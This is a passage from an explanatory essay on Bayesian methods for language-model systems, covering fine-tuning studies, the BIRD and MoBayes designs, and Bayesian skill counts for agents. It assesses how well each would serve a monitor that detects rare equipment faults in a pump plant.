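In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), the Gemma model trained on guesses chose the same flight as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. When the model trained on guesses disagreed with the program, it usually leaned towards the program's second choice. The researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from this model's internal activity. Transplanting these estimates into the model trained on correct answers improved its choices, but not to the same level, so training on guesses had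 changed both the model's beliefs and how it used them.

Neither study tested rare events, and the training may not prepare a model for them. The program gave every user the same prior, so a model could copy the program perfectly without learning to use a base rate. Qiu and colleagues report that training with other priors worked about equally well, but choosing among three flights doesn't require distinguishing a probability of 0.1% from one of 9%. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that the trained models put more probability on their top-ranked flight than the program did. Both models matched the program less often when three of a user's choices were random, which is closer to a noisy log.

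Training a monitor this way would require a program given the prior and every likelihood, which nobody has for a real plant. Engineers could instead train the monitor on invented systems, with priors as low as 1 in 100,000, and hope that the skill transfers to the real plant, as it did from flight tasks to shopping tasks.

Anyone training a monitor would also have to choose what to reward. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on problems with known answers. Rewarding accurate probabilities made the models' stated probabilities more accurate but didn't always improve their decisions, while rewarding good decisions improved only the decisions. Rewarding both improved both, but the gains depended on asking questions in the same format as in training. The reward for probabilities was one minus the squared error, which would need changing for rare failures because it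 is nearly the same for estimates of 0.1% and 1%.

### A separate program for the probabilities

Several recent systems follow Edwards' proposal, using a language model instead of human experts and a conventional program for the calculation. In *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the model lists factors that could affect an outcome, and a Bayesian network, a map of how probabilities depend on one another, calculates the result. BIRD's estimates were 30% better than those the models gave directly.

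*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two jobs more strictly, in a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions. The language model turns each reply into a symptom, a value and a level of confidence. A conventional program then updates the probability of every disease and picks the question expected to be most informative. It gives a diagnosis once one disease passes a set probability, and otherwise gives none. If the patient hedges, the program moves the likelihoods towards neutral, so a doubtful "yes" changes the probabilities less.

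MoBayes, using the small model GPT-5.4-nano and likelihoods estimated from about a million records, named the right disease first for 78% of 50 simulated patients. The much larger GPT-5.4 without MoBayes did so for 60% and cost 14 times as much per patient.

| Disease group | Patients | MoBayes | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common third | 20 | 90% | 55% |
| Middle third | 17 | 71% | 71% |
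| Rarest third | 13 | 69% | 54% |

For rare diseases, the difference is nine correct diagnoses versus seven. "Rare" here means the least common third of 49 diseases. Every patient has one of the 49, whereas nearly all the windows a monitor checks contain no fault.

Using base rates made little difference in this test. When Kesmen and colleagues gave every disease the same prior in a separate run, overall accuracy stayed at 70%, and accuracy on rare diseases rose from 8 of 13 to 10 of 13. This isn't a good reason to ignore base rates, because rare diseases were probably more common among the test patients than in the records. The program also asked at least 12 questions, which gave it enough evidence to outweigh most priors, whereas a monitor may have only one or two alarms.

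Kesmen and colleagues argue that the advantage comes from the design rather than the records. To test this, they had GPT-5.4 supply all the likelihoods and generated patients from the same model's estimates. The program raised GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy from 52% to 70%, but GPT-5.4 alone scored 72%. With Gemini models, the program scored 64% and the larger model alone scored 70%. Much of the earlier advantage over the large models therefore seems to come from the records.

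Wrong likelihoods lowered accuracy more. Accuracy fell from 70% to 52% when the program used GPT's likelihoods on patients generated from Gemini's, and from 64% to 42% the other way round, partly because the program recognised only about half of the symptoms. For the symptoms that both models described, their likelihoods had a correlation of 0.93, which could mean that both are right or that a second model is not much of an independent check. The likelihoods still differed by 7 percentage points on average. With an error of that size, a model could estimate a detector's 1% false-positive rate as 8%, and would then give an alarm an eighth of the weight it should.

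Exact calculation doesn't protect against misread evidence either. Kesmen and colleagues examined 83 wrong diagnoses across six language models. In about half, the conversation had repeatedly attributed symptoms to the patient that they didn't have. In the pump example, suppose the language model falsely reports a second alarm in one of every ten windows where only the first detector went off. The program would still calculate 9% after a reported double alarm, but the correct figure would be 0.9%, just below the threshold.

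The program was also overconfident. When it waited to diagnose until one disease reached 95% probability, at least 95% of its diagnoses should have been right. With five of the six language models, only 83% to 90% were right, although each figure comes from about 30 patients. Misread symptoms explain some of the shortfall. Another likely cause is that the program treats symptoms as independent once the disease is known, so it counts related symptoms as separate evidence. A monitor might make the same mistake by counting copies of one alarm as separate alarms.

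The way the program avoids likelihoods of zero would be a serious problem for rare failures. It scales its records to 100 cases per disease and symptom, then adds one imaginary case to each possible answer, so a yes-or-no likelihood can't fall below 1/102, or about 1%. If a detector had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, its alarms would count for about a thousand times less than they should. Engineers could fix this by using the original number of records instead of scaling them. Other things the program needs are harder to supply, such as likelihoods for failures that have happened only once or twice. It also needs a complete list of possible failures, and a new kind of fault won't be on it.

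### Counting successes and failures

An agent can also learn from a record of its results instead of relying on its memory of them. In *Bayesian-Agent*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) attach counts of verified successes and failures to each of an agent's skills, which are written procedures that it reuses. The system starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior and updates it after each task. If the same kind of failure occurs twice, the system adds a correction to the procedure. If failures dominate, it retires the skill. One failure isn't enough for either step, which makes the agent less likely to draw lessons from bad luck, the problem Nakayashiki studied.

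Wu and colleagues compared this Bayesian version with one that used the raw success rate, on 40 financial tasks. In their own agent software, the Bayesian version solved 28 tasks with each of two DeepSeek models, while the raw-rate version solved 15 and 18. In another agent framework, the Bayesian version solved 21 and 26, and the raw-rate version solved 21 and 23. The large difference in their own software may not come mainly from better estimates, because the raw-rate runs there often stopped before producing a valid answer. A second set of experiments raised one score from 45% to 65%, but it reran only the failed tasks and kept the successes, so the score could not have fallen.

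The tests didn't involve rare failures, and Wu and colleagues' derivation shows that the default prior, Beta(1, 1), suits such failures badly. For long records, the estimate using this prior has a smaller expected squared error than the raw rate only if the true rate is between about 15% and 85%. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a record of 1,000 runs, the estimate's expected squared error is about twice that of the raw rate.

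The raw rate is still unsafe for a monitor. After 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that no failure has occurred, in which case the raw rate is zero. A monitor that uses zero as its prior will ignore every later alarm, yet squared error hardly penalises this mistake. A prior that fits what engineers know about similar systems works better. With Beta(1, 999), which has the correct mean, the expected squared error is a quarter of the raw rate's.

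The rules for acting on the counts would also need to change. The system can treat a skill as reliable enough to shorten its instructions once the skill has three recorded outcomes and an estimated success rate of 72%. That may be fine for financial questions, where a failure results in one wrong answer. For the pump, the rules should include F and M, so that a single confirmed fault can justify a repair.

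Counts also require someone to find out what happened, but when a monitor dismisses an alarm, often nobody checks whether the alarm was real. If the system records every dismissed alarm as false, each missed fault lowers the estimated failure rate and makes the monitor more likely to dismiss the next alarm. Engineers can prevent this by investigating a random sample of dismissed alarms, but the sample has to be large. If 1 in 1,000 dismissed alarms is a real fault, they must check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
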